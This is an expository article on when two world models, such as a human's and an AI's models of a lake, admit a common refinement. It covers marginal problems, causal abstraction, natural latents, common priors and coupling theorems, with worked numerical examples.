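# Common Refinements of Two World Models and the Marginal Compatibility Problem

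## World models, refinements and the marginal problem

A world model is a set of variables with a probability distribution over them and, in many cases, claims about what causes what. A doctor has one of the human body, and a trained AI system may hold one in the numbers inside its network. Two world models of the same thing can use different variables, so that neither is a more detailed version of the other. A *common refinement* is one joint model that reproduces the probabilities and the causal claims of both. For probabilities alone, the question of when such a model exists is called the *marginal problem*. Statisticians have studied it since the 1940s, but the causal version is much newer.

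Suppose a human describes a lake with two variables, H1 (whether the lake is healthy) and H2 (whether the fish stock is stable). An AI that monitors the lake has learned two unnamed binary features, A1 and A2. The human and the AI see the same sensor readings, O. The human wants the lake to be healthy, while the AI forecasts and plans in terms of A1 and A2. Checking whether a plan serves the human's wish requires connecting H1 with A1 and A2, which a joint model over all five variables would do.

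### Variables, tables and causes

A variable is anything that takes one of several values, as H1 takes "healthy" or "unhealthy". A joint distribution assigns a probability to every combination of values. For the human's two variables it might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| | Stock stable | Stock unstable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lake healthy | 0.63 | 0.07 | 0.70 |
| Lake unhealthy | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
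| Total | 0.69 | 0.31 | 1 |

The totals at the edge are *marginal* distributions. Summing the joint distribution over the variables you want to drop gives a marginal. For example, the lake is healthy with probability 0.63 + 0.07 = 0.70. From now on, a *table* is a joint distribution over some of the variables, usually not all.

Such a table doesn't show what would happen if somebody changed the lake. Answering that requires a *structural causal model*, or SCM. In *Causal Inference Through the Structural Causal Marginal Problem*, Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2022) build an SCM from observed variables, unobserved random inputs with a probability distribution, and one function for each observed variable, which computes it from its direct causes and its own input. In the lake example, suppose H1 is healthy with probability 0.7 and the random input to H2 determines the type of fish stock.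 With probability 0.2 the stock is robust and stays stable whatever happens, with probability 0.7 it is sensitive and stable only in a healthy lake, and with probability 0.1 it is doomed either way. These equations reproduce the table above exactly.

An *intervention* replaces the function for one variable with a fixed value and leaves the other functions alone. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, gives the example of a smoke machine. Seeing smoke makes fire more probable, but smoke from a machine need not. In the lake, observing a stable stock should raise the probability of a healthy lake from 0.70 to 0.63/0.69, about 0.91. If trucks restock the lake every week, the stock is just as stable, but the probability stays at 0.70. The usual notation for this intervention is do(H2 = stable).

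A *counterfactual* concerns what would have happened in a case that has already turned out some other way. Suppose the lake is unhealthy and the stock is unstable, and we ask whether the stock would have been stable in a healthy lake. The stock can't be of the robust sort, so it must be of the sensitive sort (0.7) or the doomed sort (0.1), and the probability that it would have been stable is 0.7/0.8, or 7/8. A different set of equations can match the same table and give the same result for every intervention, but make that probability 1.

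*Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) labels these kinds of reasoning seeing, doing and imagining. They form a hierarchy in which a model that can answer questions at one level can also answer those at the levels below, but generally not those above (Schooltink and Zennaro, *Multi-Level Causal Embeddings*, 2026). A joint model of the lake must therefore meet more requirements if the human and the AI make causal claims than if they only report frequencies.

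### What it takes to refine a model

One model refines another if a fixed mapping recovers every claim of the coarser model from the finer one. The exact requirement depends on the kind of claims the coarser model contains.

The simplest case involves possibilities without probabilities. A *partition* divides a set into cells that do not overlap and together cover everything. Sorting a deck of cards by suit refines the sorting by colour, because every suit lies wholly inside one colour. Suppose the possible states of the lake are sorted into four cells by the human's H1 and H2, and separately into four cells by the AI's A1 and A2. Neither partition need refine the other, but each state lies in exactly one of the human's cells and one of the AI's, and so in exactly one intersection of the two. The non-empty intersections, of which there are at most sixteen, therefore form a partition that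 refines both. By the same reasoning, any two partitions of the same set have a common refinement. This works even if nobody can list the underlying states of the lake, since pairs of a human description and an AI description can stand in for them.

The open question is whether the probabilities and causal claims of both sides can sit on those cells together.

For probabilities, refinement means that the coarse distribution comes back by summing. If p is the distribution over fine states s, and the mapping τ sends each fine state to a coarse one, then the coarse state c must have probability

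q(c) = Σ p(s), summed over all s with τ(s) = c.

Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, give an example with 99 voters, two campaign advertisements and a proposition on the ballot. The fine model has a variable for every voter. The coarse model keeps only the winner and the vote totals of three groups of voters. The probability that the proposition passes is the sum of the probabilities of all the individual vote patterns with at least 50 votes in favour.

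Causal claims ask for more, because the sums have to come out right after interventions as well. Beckers and Halpern start from a condition due to Rubenstein and colleagues. Take any permitted intervention i on the fine model, and let ω(i) be its counterpart in the coarse one. There are two ways to get a coarse distribution out of i. One can intervene in the fine model and then sum, or translate the intervention first and carry it out in the coarse model. The condition is that both routes lead to the same distribution:

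Pr_coarse under ω(i) = τ(Pr_fine under i), for every permitted i.

In the election, the permitted interventions are airing an advertisement and blocking it. Fixing voter 3's vote has no obvious counterpart among group totals. So whether one causal model refines another depends on which interventions are permitted. Beckers and Halpern find the condition too loose and tighten it.

*Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (Englberger and Dhami, 2025) gives a version of the condition that shows how restrictive it is. If the coarse model merges several fine values into one, setting the variable to any of those values must have the same effect at the coarse level. Suppose removing phosphate and removing mercury each make the lake healthy, but the fish respond differently to the two. Then do(H1 = healthy) has no single effect in the finer model, and that model cannot refine a causal model in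 which the intervention does have a single effect, even though the human's probabilities might be perfectly accurate. *Comparing Causal Frameworks* (2023) extends the same idea to counterfactuals, and requires the mapping to turn the fine model's whole counterfactual distribution into the coarse model's.

The literature is mostly about the converse of this relation, *causal abstraction*. The coarse model abstracts the fine one exactly when the fine one refines it. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) use it to ask when a readable algorithm is a faithful simplification of a neural network. They show that a standard kind of abstraction can be broken down into dropping variables, merging variables and merging values. The ways to refine a causal model are the reverse of these: adding a variable, splitting one variable into several, or splitting one value into several.

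### The marginal problem

Summing takes a joint distribution to its tables without any difficulty. The marginal problem is the way back. Following Jha and Nechita (2024), in *On random classical marginal problems with applications to quantum information theory*, take variables X1, …, Xn with finitely many values each, and tables p1, …, pm, where pj covers a subset Sj of the variables. Is there one joint distribution p over all n variables such that, for every j,

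pj = Σ p, summed over the variables outside Sj?

The tables are *compatible* if they are all marginals of a single joint distribution p. The unknowns are the entries of p, which must not be negative, and each table entry gives one linear equation. *The Inflation Technique for Causal Inference with Latent Variables* (2016) distinguishes two versions of the problem: deciding whether tables with specific numbers are compatible, and finding the conditions that unspecified numbers must meet for a joint distribution to exist.

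A joint model can reproduce a set of tables only if tables that share variables give those variables the same distribution. Tables that meet this condition are *locally consistent*. For example, if the human's model makes low oxygen readings twice as frequent as the AI's does, no joint model can reproduce both.

Local consistency does not guarantee a joint distribution, however. Jha and Nechita show this with three variables that take the values 0 and 1. Each pair of variables has a table that gives probability 1/2 to (0,1) and 1/2 to (1,0), so the two variables always differ. The tables are locally consistent because each variable is a fair coin in both tables that contain it. But if X1 differs from X2, and X2 differs from X3, then X1 equals X3, which has probability zero in the third table. Any two of the tables fit a single joint distribution, and the contradiction appears only when the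 third closes the loop. A theorem that Vorob'ev proved in 1962 identifies the overlap patterns for which local consistency is enough.

The human's full model of the lake is a table over H1, H2 and O, and the AI's is a table over A1, A2 and O. The two models share only the sensor readings, O, so they are compatible whenever they agree on O. Adding tables that connect the human's variables directly with the AI's can create loops.

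Gresele and colleagues pose the *causal marginal problem*. Given causal models M1, …, Mm over overlapping sets of variables W1, …, Wm, the task is to find all joint causal models over the union of those sets that are consistent with every Mj. A joint model is interventionally consistent with Mj if it gives the same distributions over Wj as Mj under every intervention on Wj. It is counterfactually consistent if the counterfactual distributions over Wj also match.

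The motivating case is a patient, Alice, who took a treatment and wonders how she would have fared without it. A randomised trial measured the treatment's effect on recovery, and a separate study measured the effect of a rare condition on recovery. No study covers the treatment and the condition together. What Alice can learn depends on which joint causal models fit both studies, and there may be many such models or none.

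An SCM also determines an ordinary table, which holds when nobody intervenes. If the tables of two SCMs are incompatible, no joint SCM exists, and there is no need to check the causal claims. If the tables are compatible, the causal claims still need a separate check.

In both problems, a shared variable must have the same meaning in every model. Schooltink and Zennaro relax this requirement with two models of a forest. One has a single variable for deer, and the other has separate variables for red deer and fallow deer. They map both into a third model that counts only deer. This third model is a common coarsening, so it has no variable for somebody who cares about red deer in particular. The lake example needs a common refinement instead, which keeps every distinction in either model.

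### Values that belong to another model's variables

The concern that a change of variables can leave an agent's goals undefined goes back to *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011). An ontology here is an agent's model of its environment, and a utility function assigns a number to each state in that model. De Blanc imagines an agent that knows classical physics and whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which depends on the motion of atoms. If the agent adopts a quantum ontology, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, its utility function has nothing to apply to. De Blanc calls this an *ontological crisis*, which the agent must resolve before it can plan.

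Defining the goal over sensor readings would avoid the crisis, because the readings stay the same when the ontology changes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory, because a reading is only a proxy for what the designers care about and the agent may learn to manipulate it. In the lake example, a goal over O would score a tampered oxygen sensor as highly as a healthy lake.

De Blanc proposes a mapping φ from new states to old ones. The agent evaluates a new state by mapping it through φ and applying the old utility function to the result. The mapping is probabilistic, so one new state can correspond to a mixture of old ones. De Blanc chooses φ by looking for the pair of mappings, one in each direction, that lets each model best predict the other's state transitions and sensor outputs.

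In the test case, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four locations and wants to be at the right-hand end. It then learns that there are five. In the best of ten runs, the search matched each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one, and split the new middle location almost evenly between the two old inner ones. The right-hand end kept its utility of 1 and the other locations got 0, as one would hope. If the goal had been the third of the four old locations, the new middle location would have got a utility of about one half, and it's much less clear that this is right. De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and says it requires too much computation for large ontologies.

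The two corridor models have no common refinement. From the left-hand end, the agent sees the right-hand end after three steps in the old model and after four in the new one, so the models disagree about observations and one of them is wrong. In the lake example, the human and the AI may both be right about everything they can observe, and neither has to give up a model. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, study this situation, in which two agents agree about the observations but explain them by different hidden variables. They ask when one agent's hidden variable must be a function of the other's. A common refinement requires less, since a joint model can leave H1 uncertain even when A1 and A2 are known exactly.

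That is already enough to evaluate the AI's states by the human's standard. Let u(h) be the value the human attaches to description h, and let J be a joint model. The AI's state a then has the value

Σ u(h) · J(h | a), summed over all h,

where J(h | a) is the probability of h given a. If a healthy lake is worth 1 and an unhealthy one 0, this is just the probability that the lake is healthy given what the AI knows. The conditional probabilities do the work of de Blanc's φ, but they have to respect what both models already claim and do not come from a search for the closest match.

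Common refinements need not be unique. Suppose, ignoring the sensors, that the lake is healthy with probability 0.7 and that A1 = 1 with probability 0.7. In one joint model, the lake is healthy exactly when A1 = 1, so A1 = 1 has value 1 to the human. In another, the two are independent, and A1 = 1 has value 0.7.

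## Two complete models that share their observations

Adding the sensor readings back narrows the set of possible joint models of the lake, but rarely to a single one. Take one variable from each model, H1 from the human's and A1 from the AI's, and let O be a single sensor reading, 1 for normal oxygen and 0 for low. The human has a full table over H1 and O, and the AI has a full table over A1 and O, but no table contains both H1 and A1.

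### Joining the tables at the sensors

A joint model exists exactly when both tables give O the same distribution. The "only when" half is just local consistency. For the other half, write p_H and p_A for the two tables and p(o) for the distribution of O that they share, and define

J(h, a, o) = p_H(h, o) · p_A(a, o) / p(o),

with J = 0 wherever p(o) = 0. No entry is negative. Summing over a turns p_A(a, o) into p(o), which cancels and leaves p_H(h, o). Summing over h leaves p_A(a, o) in the same way. So J is a joint distribution that reproduces both tables.

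We can sample from J by drawing a reading, then separately drawing H1 from the human's probabilities for that reading and A1 from the AI's. This makes H1 and A1 *conditionally independent* given O, meaning that once you know the reading, learning one variable doesn't help you predict the other. The same proof works if h and a stand for lists of variables, so it also covers the full models with H2 and A2.

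Some new invented numbers show how little this settles. Let P(O=1) be 0.4. The human gives a healthy lake probability 0.8 after a normal reading and 0.3 after a low one, and the AI's probabilities for A1 = 1 are 0.7 and 0.2. Overall, the lake is healthy with probability 0.4 · 0.8 + 0.6 · 0.3 = 0.50, and A1 = 1 has probability 0.40. Under J, the two occur together with probability

0.4 · 0.8 · 0.7 + 0.6 · 0.3 · 0.2 = 0.26.

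Other joint models give other answers. After a normal reading, H1 = 1 takes up 0.8 of the probability and A1 = 1 takes up 0.7. They can't overlap by more than 0.7, and since they add up to 1.5, they must overlap by at least 0.5. After a low reading the overlap can be anything from 0 to 0.2. In general, if the two events have probabilities x and y given a reading, then

max(0, x + y − 1) ≤ P(both, given the reading) ≤ min(x, y).

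Statisticians call these the Fréchet bounds. Mixing the two extreme cases can produce any value in between, and the choice for one reading does not restrict the choice for the other. Weighting the bounds by the probabilities of the readings gives a lower limit of 0.4 · 0.5 + 0.6 · 0 = 0.20 and an upper limit of 0.4 · 0.7 + 0.6 · 0.2 = 0.40.

| P(H1 = 1 and A1 = 1) | Chance of a healthy lake if A1 = 1 | Chance of a healthy lake if A1 = 0 |
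|---|---|---|
| 0.20 (lowest) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.26 (J) | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| 0.40 (highest) | 1.00 | 0.17 |

At 0.40, A1 = 1 implies a healthy lake. At 0.20, the two are independent overall, since 0.50 · 0.40 = 0.20, and someone who learned only the value of A1 would learn nothing about the lake. All three joints reproduce both tables exactly, so a common refinement exists, but it does not determine a translation. More readings from the same sensors would not help, because they only bear on probabilities on which the two models already agree. Narrowing the range requires a claim about H1 and A1 together, such as a translation rule or table.

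The sensors still narrow the range of possible overlaps. Without them, the overall probabilities of 0.50 and 0.40 would allow any overlap from 0 to 0.40. For a single reading, the gap between the two bounds equals the smallest of the probabilities of H1 = 1, H1 = 0, A1 = 1 and A1 = 0 given that reading. Here it is 0.2 for both readings. If a reading determined either H1 or A1, the gap for that reading would be zero. The translation therefore remains open only for readings that leave both variables uncertain.

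### Choosing one joint by maximum entropy

People often pick one joint from the range by taking the one with the highest *entropy*, the sum of −p log p over all combinations of values, which measures how unpredictable a distribution is. Malvestuto (2010), in *Tree and Local Computations in a Cross-Entropy Minimization Problem with Marginal Constraints*, recalls that compatible tables always have exactly one joint distribution of maximum entropy. For two tables that overlap in O, it is J, because the entropy of H1 and A1 together, given a reading, cannot exceed the sum of their separate entropies, which the tables fix. It reaches that sum only if H1 and A1 are independent given the reading. In the lake example, J has an entropy of 2.57 bits, compared with 2.46 at the lower bound and 2.13 at the upper.

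One attraction of the maximum-entropy joint is that, as Malvestuto notes, it gives positive probability to every combination that any other joint allows. At the upper bound, A1 = 1 with an unhealthy lake is impossible, although neither the human nor the AI has claimed that it is.

But maximum entropy is only a default. In *Estimating Joint Interventional Distributions from Marginal Interventional Data*, Garrido Mejia, Kirschbaum and colleagues (2024) stress that it gives a guess consistent with the given statistics and is not meant to recover the true distribution. Anyone using J to translate between world models should look closely at what that guess consists of.

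Once the sensor reading is known, the AI's variable A1 doesn't change the probability J gives to a healthy lake. After a normal reading, for example, that probability is 0.8 whether A1 is 1 or 0. If the AI's model has information about the lake that the sensors miss, J does not include it.

### Translating through the sensors

Let the human's world model consist of a set S of possible histories of the lake, a probability distribution P over them, and a function obs that gives the sensor readings each history would produce. The AI's model has its own histories S′, distribution P′ and function obs′, and both functions give the same kind of readings. The human wants a mapping c from S′ to S that sends each of the AI's histories to the corresponding history in S. The AI could then answer a question about the lake by working out what happened in its own terms, applying c, and reading the answer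 from the resulting history in S.

There is also an indirect route. Take one of the AI's histories s′, compute the readings obs′(s′), and give the answer that a human would reach from those readings alone. In symbols, the indirect route translates s′ into the distribution

P(s | obs(s) = obs′(s′)).

Drawing s′ from P′ and then s from this distribution gives the conditional-independence joint, so the maximum-entropy choice and the indirect translation are the same.

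Suppose algae coat the oxygen probe, so it keeps reporting normal levels while the lake dies. The AI's model includes the algae. The mapping c sends this history to one with a broken probe and a dying lake, which the human's model also contains, though with low probability. The indirect route sends it mostly to histories with a healthy lake, because people usually infer that from normal readings. If c preserves the readings and turns P′ into P, both translations yield joint models that fully reproduce the human's model and the AI's, so we cannot tell the translations apart by checking compatibility.

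Training might not distinguish between them either. If people can judge the AI's answers only by the readings, the indirect route will get a perfect score. It may also be simpler to learn, since it needs only the two world models, while c could itself be complicated. This argument is not conclusive, because a human world model might be easy to describe given c, and that simplification would then make up for the complexity of c.

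One response is to use better sensors. The bounds show that if a reading settles H1, there is no room for error in the translation. Another response is to require that c map small changes to small changes. If the algae coat only part of the probe and the readings flicker, even the indirect route yields a broken probe. If they then coat the rest, the indirect route jumps to a healthy lake, while c moves to another state in which the probe is broken. Requiring translations to vary smoothly might therefore exclude the indirect route. But it is difficult to define a small change among the AI's own states without already having a translation.

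### Natural latents

None of this would be a problem if H1 were a function of the AI's variables and the human knew that it had to be. Wentworth and Lorell work out when such a guarantee is possible. They call the unobserved variables in a model *latents*, and split the observations into two parts, X1 and X2, such as readings from the north and south ends of the lake. Both agents give X1 and X2 the same joint distribution. Each agent's latent must also *mediate* between the two parts, which means that X1 and X2 are independent given the latent. In the lake example, the latent must account for all of the dependence between the north and south readings.

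A latent is *redundant* if you can compute it from X1 alone and also from X2 alone. A *natural latent* both mediates and is redundant. The temperature of a gas in equilibrium is approximately a natural latent. You can determine it from any sizeable chunk of the gas, and the detailed states of two distant chunks are roughly independent once you know it.

Wentworth and Lorell's main theorem applies to an agent whose latent mediates. The agent can guarantee that its latent is a function of every mediating latent the other agent could use if and only if its own latent is natural.

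If the human's latent N is natural, it is a function of the AI's latent L. The two parts X1 and X2 are independent given L, and N is a function of each, so N is independent of itself given L. Only a constant is independent of itself, so each value of L allows only one value of N. Conversely, if N is guaranteed to be a function of whatever latent the AI uses, N must be redundant, meaning that it is a function of X1 and also of X2. The AI might use X1 as its latent, since X1 trivially mediates between X1 and X2, so N must be a function of X1. The AI might equally use X2, so N must also be a function of X2.

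If both latents are natural, each is a function of the other, so the human and the AI have the same variable under two names.

Redundancy also removes the freedom in the joint model. If the observations determine N, its probability given any reading is 0 or 1, so the bounds coincide. In a March 2025 version of the paper, Wentworth and Lorell used a looser definition that let a latent stay uncertain given the observations. They then had to specify how the two latents relate beyond the observations, and assumed they were conditionally independent. They point out that an agent can always ensure this by replacing its latent with a fresh random draw that has the same probabilities given the readings. But if H1 were replaced this way, the model would no longer include the lake's health, which is a loss for somebody who cares about the lake.

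H1 in the worked example is not a natural latent, because a normal reading leaves it at 0.8. Exact natural latents are rare, because one exists only if X1 and X2 are independent given some quantity that either part determines exactly. The theorem still holds approximately when there are small errors in mediation and redundancy. The uncertainty left in N once L is known, measured as entropy in bits, is at most the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error.

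Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a coin whose bias is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Somebody flips it 1,000 times, takes the median, and then flips it another 1,000 times. Given the second batch, the first batch's median has 0.058 bits of uncertainty on average, nearly all from coins close to fair. The two batches are independent given the bias, so mediation holds exactly and the bias determines the median to within about 0.12 bits.

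The requirement that both agents predict the same observations is much more fragile. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* considers agents whose predictions agree only approximately. Suppose one agent expects both sensors always to read zero. A second agent expects the same, except that with probability one in a million both sensors send the same random string of ten million bits. The probabilities the two agents assign to any event differ by at most one in a million. Yet the second agent's natural latent, the string, has about ten bits of entropy under that agent's model, and the first agent's latent is a constant that determines none of it.

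### When the AI predicts the sensors better

An AI worth consulting will often predict the readings better than the human, so the two distributions over O will differ. Suppose the human assigns probability 0.4 to a normal reading tomorrow and the AI assigns 0.7. No joint model can reproduce both numbers as they stand. Whether the conflict is real depends on where the AI's number comes from.

The AI might have seen a rain gauge upstream. Suppose the gauge leads it to forecast 0.7 on 40% of days and 0.2 on the other 60%. Its average forecast is 0.4 · 0.7 + 0.6 · 0.2 = 0.40, which matches the human's forecast. Both forecasts can then come from a single prior distribution over the gauge and the sensor. The human reports the prior's overall probability that O = 1, and the AI reports the probability given the gauge. Once the gauge is added to the AI's table, both tables again give O the same distribution,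 so the construction of J applies.

Now suppose the AI forecasts 0.7 on some days and 0.5 on the rest. No weighted average of 0.7 and 0.5 equals the human's 0.4. Whatever the gauge shows, the AI gives normal readings a higher probability than the human does, so their priors differ. A single day's forecasts of 0.4 and 0.7 are consistent with either explanation. To tell which is correct, we need to know what the AI would forecast on other evidence.

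Training data count as evidence too, so a human shares the AI's prior if and only if they would adopt its forecasts after studying the same records. This test is less reliable in practice because people have limited computation and often can't work out what their own prior implies.

### Common priors and bets

The condition becomes more symmetrical when each side has evidence the other lacks. Each side's evidence sorts the same finite set of states of the world into cells, and in each cell that side holds a belief, which is a probability distribution over the states. A *prior* for one side is a distribution that yields those beliefs when conditioned on the cells. Samet (1996), in *Common Priors and Separation of Convex Sets*, observes that a side's priors are exactly the weighted averages of the beliefs it might hold. A *common prior* is a prior for both sides, so it is a joint model of everything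 both sides believe under every state of their evidence.

A common prior does not require a shared past. A human and an AI were never in a common position before their evidence arrived, and Hellman and Pintér (2025) note in *Consistent Beliefs without Common Prior* that this earlier stage is a fiction in many applications. The common prior still shows that the two sides' beliefs are consistent.

For two sides and finitely many states, Samet proves that a common prior exists if and only if there is no bet from which both sides expect to gain in every state. He credits Morris with the first proof. A bet is a payment from one side to the other that depends on the state and may be negative. If a common prior exists, the two sides' expectations of the payment have the same average under it, so the payer and the receiver can't both expect a profit in every state. If none exists, the two sides'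 sets of priors don't overlap. Both sets are closed, bounded and convex (a convex set contains every average of its members), so a flat surface can separate them. The coefficients of that surface are the payments in the bet.

If the AI's forecast is always either 0.7 or 0.5, the human can sell it a ticket for 0.45 that pays 1 if tomorrow's reading is normal. The human expects to pay out 0.40 and gain 0.05. The AI expects to gain 0.25 when its forecast is 0.7 and 0.05 when it is 0.5, so it buys every day. If the forecasts were 0.7 and 0.2, the AI would buy only when its forecast was 0.7, and a human who understood this would refuse to sell.

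A common prior can also exist only because one side gives probability zero to the cases in which the two would disagree. Suppose the human is certain that the probe works, while the AI has a test that sometimes shows the probe to be fouled. If they agree about everything else, the human's distribution is a common prior. No bet makes both sides expect a gain in every state. But the human would expect to lose nothing by promising to pay the AI if the probe is fouled, and the AI would expect a gain whenever its test showed fouling.

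Hellman and Pintér call a bet like this *acceptable*, meaning that nobody expects a loss in any state and somebody expects a gain in at least one. They credit Morris with the theorem that, with finitely many states, there is no acceptable bet if and only if some common prior gives positive probability to every belief either side might hold. This condition is more useful to a human who relies on an AI, because a joint model that rules out fouled probes can't translate what the AI learns about them.

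With infinitely many states, it is harder to derive a joint model from the absence of a bet. The first theorem can fail without extra assumptions. Hellman and Pintér extend the second, but only by replacing the common prior with a condition on how the two sides' sets of priors are positioned relative to each other. They construct two cases in which the sets have the same intersection but only one case admits an acceptable bet, so no distribution chosen from the intersection could distinguish the two cases.

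Hellman's *Almost Common Priors* defines a *prior distance* δ, which measures how far apart the two sides' priors are. It cannot be common knowledge that both sides expect to gain δ times the largest payment in the bet. In the ticket example, the largest payment is 0.55 and each side expects to gain at least 0.05, so the prior distance is at least 0.09. New information can reduce this distance but never increases it.

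If the human decides to trust the AI's prior over readings, they can partly repair the disagreement. When tables disagree, Malvestuto proposes taking one as the reference and adjusting the others to it, and notes that a different reference may give a different result. Suppose the AI forecasts 0.7 on half of all days and 0.5 on the other half, so its overall probability of a normal reading is 0.6. Taking its table as the reference keeps the human's probabilities of a healthy lake given each reading, 0.8 and 0.3, but raises the overall probability of a healthy lake from 0.50 to 0.6 · 0.8 + 0.4 · 0.3 = 0.60. The adjusted tables have a joint distribution, but it no longer refines the human's original model, and it keeps any error in the human's probability of a healthy lake given a normal reading.

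## Two models linked by translated concepts

Every claim about how the human's variables relate to the AI's rules out some of the joint models consistent with the sensor readings. A set of claims can rule out all of them, even when the human and the AI agree about every reading. This can happen with strict *translation rules*, which specify which states of the two models can occur together, and with *translation tables*, which give only frequencies.

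### Rules without exceptions

Suppose the human classifies each day by the lake's condition as healthy (h1), strained (h2) or dying (h3). The AI sorts the same days into four clusters, a1 to a4. An ecologist examines examples from each cluster and sets three rules. A healthy day always falls in a1 or a2, a strained day in a2, and a dying day in a2, a3 or a4. The probabilities, again invented, are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for the human's categories and 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2 for the AI's.

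Without the rules, a joint model would certainly exist. Multiplying separate distributions together always gives a joint distribution that has them as marginals, as *Bell inequalities and Entanglement* points out. But the product gives positive probability to all twelve pairs of categories, and the rules forbid six of them. Whether the remaining six pairs can carry all the probability is easiest to see by going through every group of human categories:

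| Human categories | Probability | AI categories the rules allow | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 0.5 | a1, a2 | 0.6 |
| h2 | 0.3 | a2 | 0.3 |
| h3 | 0.2 | a2, a3, a4 | 0.7 |
| h1, h2 | 0.8 | a1, a2 | 0.6 |
| h1, h3 | 0.7 | all four | 1 |
| h2, h3 | 0.5 | a2, a3, a4 | 0.7 |

Each category passes on its own. But healthy and strained days together make up 0.8 of all days, and the rules allow them only a1 and a2, which make up 0.6. The same conflict appears on the AI's side, where days in a3 or a4 can only be dying days, but a3 and a4 together make up 0.4 of all days and dying days make up 0.2.

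The check works for any two probability models. One event lies inside another if it can't happen without the other. Under the rules, "healthy or strained" lies inside "a1 or a2". The two models have a joint model exactly when an event in one model is never more probable than an event in the other model that it lies inside. Mathematicians call the joint model a *common extension*. The subject goes back at least to Guy's *Common extensions of finitely additive probability measures* (1961).

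One half of the theorem is immediate because the inequality holds in every joint model. Cardona, Mejía and Uribe-Zapata (2025) give a short proof of the other half in *Finitely additive measures on Boolean algebras*. A joint model could fail to exist only if some weighted sum of the human's events never exceeded a weighted sum of the AI's events, but the corresponding weighted sum of the human's probabilities was greater than the AI's. The proof splits both sums into layers. For each k, the states where the human's sum is at least k form a human event, which lies inside the AI event where the AI's sum is at least k. The inequality for single events therefore applies to each layer, and adding the layers gives the inequality for the weighted sums.

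Fremlin (2009), in *Perfect measures and disintegrations*, gives an equivalent form of the condition that is sometimes quicker to use. If an event in one model excludes an event in the other, their probabilities must add up to at most 1. Here "healthy or strained" excludes "a3 or a4", but their probabilities are 0.8 and 0.4, which add up to 1.2, so the condition fails.

With finitely many categories, there is no need to look at every pair of events. Let U be a group of human categories, and let N(U) be the AI categories that the rules allow for at least one member of U. A joint distribution that respects the rules exists if and only if

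P_H(U) ≤ P_A(N(U)), for every group U.

This is the finite case of Strassen's theorem, from *The Existence of Probability Measures with Given Marginals* (1965). Probabilists call a joint distribution with two given marginals a *coupling*. Strassen's proof used analysis, but *Couplings and Matchings* (Koperberg, 2022) proves the finite case by elementary combinatorics.

### Probability as a flow

We can picture probability as water. The human's categories are tanks holding 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 litres, and the AI's are empty tanks with room for 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2. A pipe connects each pair the rules allow. A joint model is a way of moving all the water through the pipes. For example, the amount that flows from h1 to a2 is the probability that a day is healthy and falls in a2.

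Every pipe in the example starts at h3 or ends at a1 or a2. Those three tanks hold 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.8 litres, so no more than 0.8 can get through. A set of bottlenecks like this is called a *cut*. The largest flow always equals the capacity of the smallest cut. This is the max-flow min-cut theorem, which *Probabilistic Couplings for Probabilistic Reasoning* (2017) uses to prove a finite coupling result. In the example, 0.8 litres do get through, and the other 0.2 has to move between tanks that no pipe connects.

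The days can be assigned in more than one way. Healthy days might fill a1 and take 0.2 of a2, leaving room there for only 0.1 of strained days. If dying days fill a3, the remaining 0.2 of strained days must go into a4. Alternatively, strained days could fill a2 and dying days could be split evenly between a3 and a4, leaving 0.2 of healthy days to go into a3 and a4. The total that breaks the rules is the same in both joint models, but they differ in which days are the exceptions.

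Koperberg also proves a version of Strassen's theorem for rules that may fail with probability ε. The allowed pairs can carry at least 1 − ε of the probability if and only if

P_H(U) ≤ P_A(N(U)) + ε, for every group U.

The largest excess in the table is 0.2, so that is the smallest possible ε.

The proof uses Hall's marriage theorem of 1935, and a ten-day example shows how. Suppose we write each day's human category on a white card and its AI category on a blue card, then shuffle both piles. By Hall's theorem, all the cards can be paired within the rules if and only if every group of white cards has at least as many permitted blue partners as it has members. The eight white cards marked h1 or h2 have only six permitted partners, so they cannot all be paired. Now suppose we add two jokers to each pile, and a joker can pair with any card. Every group of white cards gains two partners, so Hall's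 condition holds and all twelve pairs can form. At most four of these pairs contain a joker, so at least eight are ordinary pairs that obey the rules. The remaining two white and two blue cards must be paired against the rules, which is 2 days in 10.

Checking every group soon becomes impractical, since twenty human categories form more than a million groups. But Koperberg notes that any method for finding a maximum flow will also find the coupling, without listing the groups.

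The failing group also narrows down which rules might be wrong. Any joint model must put at least 0.2 of its probability on days that pair healthy or strained with a3 or a4. Allowing any one of those four pairs, such as strained days in a4, would make a joint model possible. Allowing strained or dying days in a1 would not.

A human might prefer to keep the rules and tolerate rare exceptions. Fremlin gives a condition for a joint model to exist when there are limits on how often particular pairs may occur. For every group U of human categories and every group V of AI categories, P_H(U) + P_A(V) − 1 must not exceed the sum of the limits on the pairs between them. For healthy or strained days and a3 or a4, the left side is 0.8 + 0.4 − 1 = 0.2. If each forbidden pair may occur on 5% of days, the four relevant limits add up to 0.2, and a joint model exists. If each may occur on only 4% of days,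 the limits add up to 0.16, and no joint model exists.

### Ordered and continuous scales

The check is much shorter if the rule follows an order. Suppose the human grades damage to the lake from 1 to 5, the AI issues an alarm from 1 to 5, and the rule is that the alarm must never be lower than the damage. Then we only need to check that, for each threshold from 2 to 5, damage at or above it is no more probable than an alarm at or above it. This takes 4 comparisons instead of the 30 needed to go through the groups. *Coupling Theory, Optimal Transport, and Strassen's Theorem for Eventual Domination* (2025) gives the general statement, which also covers continuous scales.

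On a continuous scale, there may be no joint distribution that always obeys a rule, even if some break it as rarely as you like. Let the human's grade x and the AI's grade y both be spread evenly between 0 and 1, and let the rule be that y is strictly greater than x. If y is x + 0.001, with 1 subtracted whenever the sum passes 1, the rule is broken on only one day in a thousand, and replacing 0.001 with a smaller number makes violations rarer still. But no joint distribution obeys the rule completely, because y would then have a higher average than x, and both averages are 1/2. Fremlin uses this example to distinguish ordinary probability from finitely additive probability, which requires probabilities to add up only over finitely many events and does allow a joint model here.

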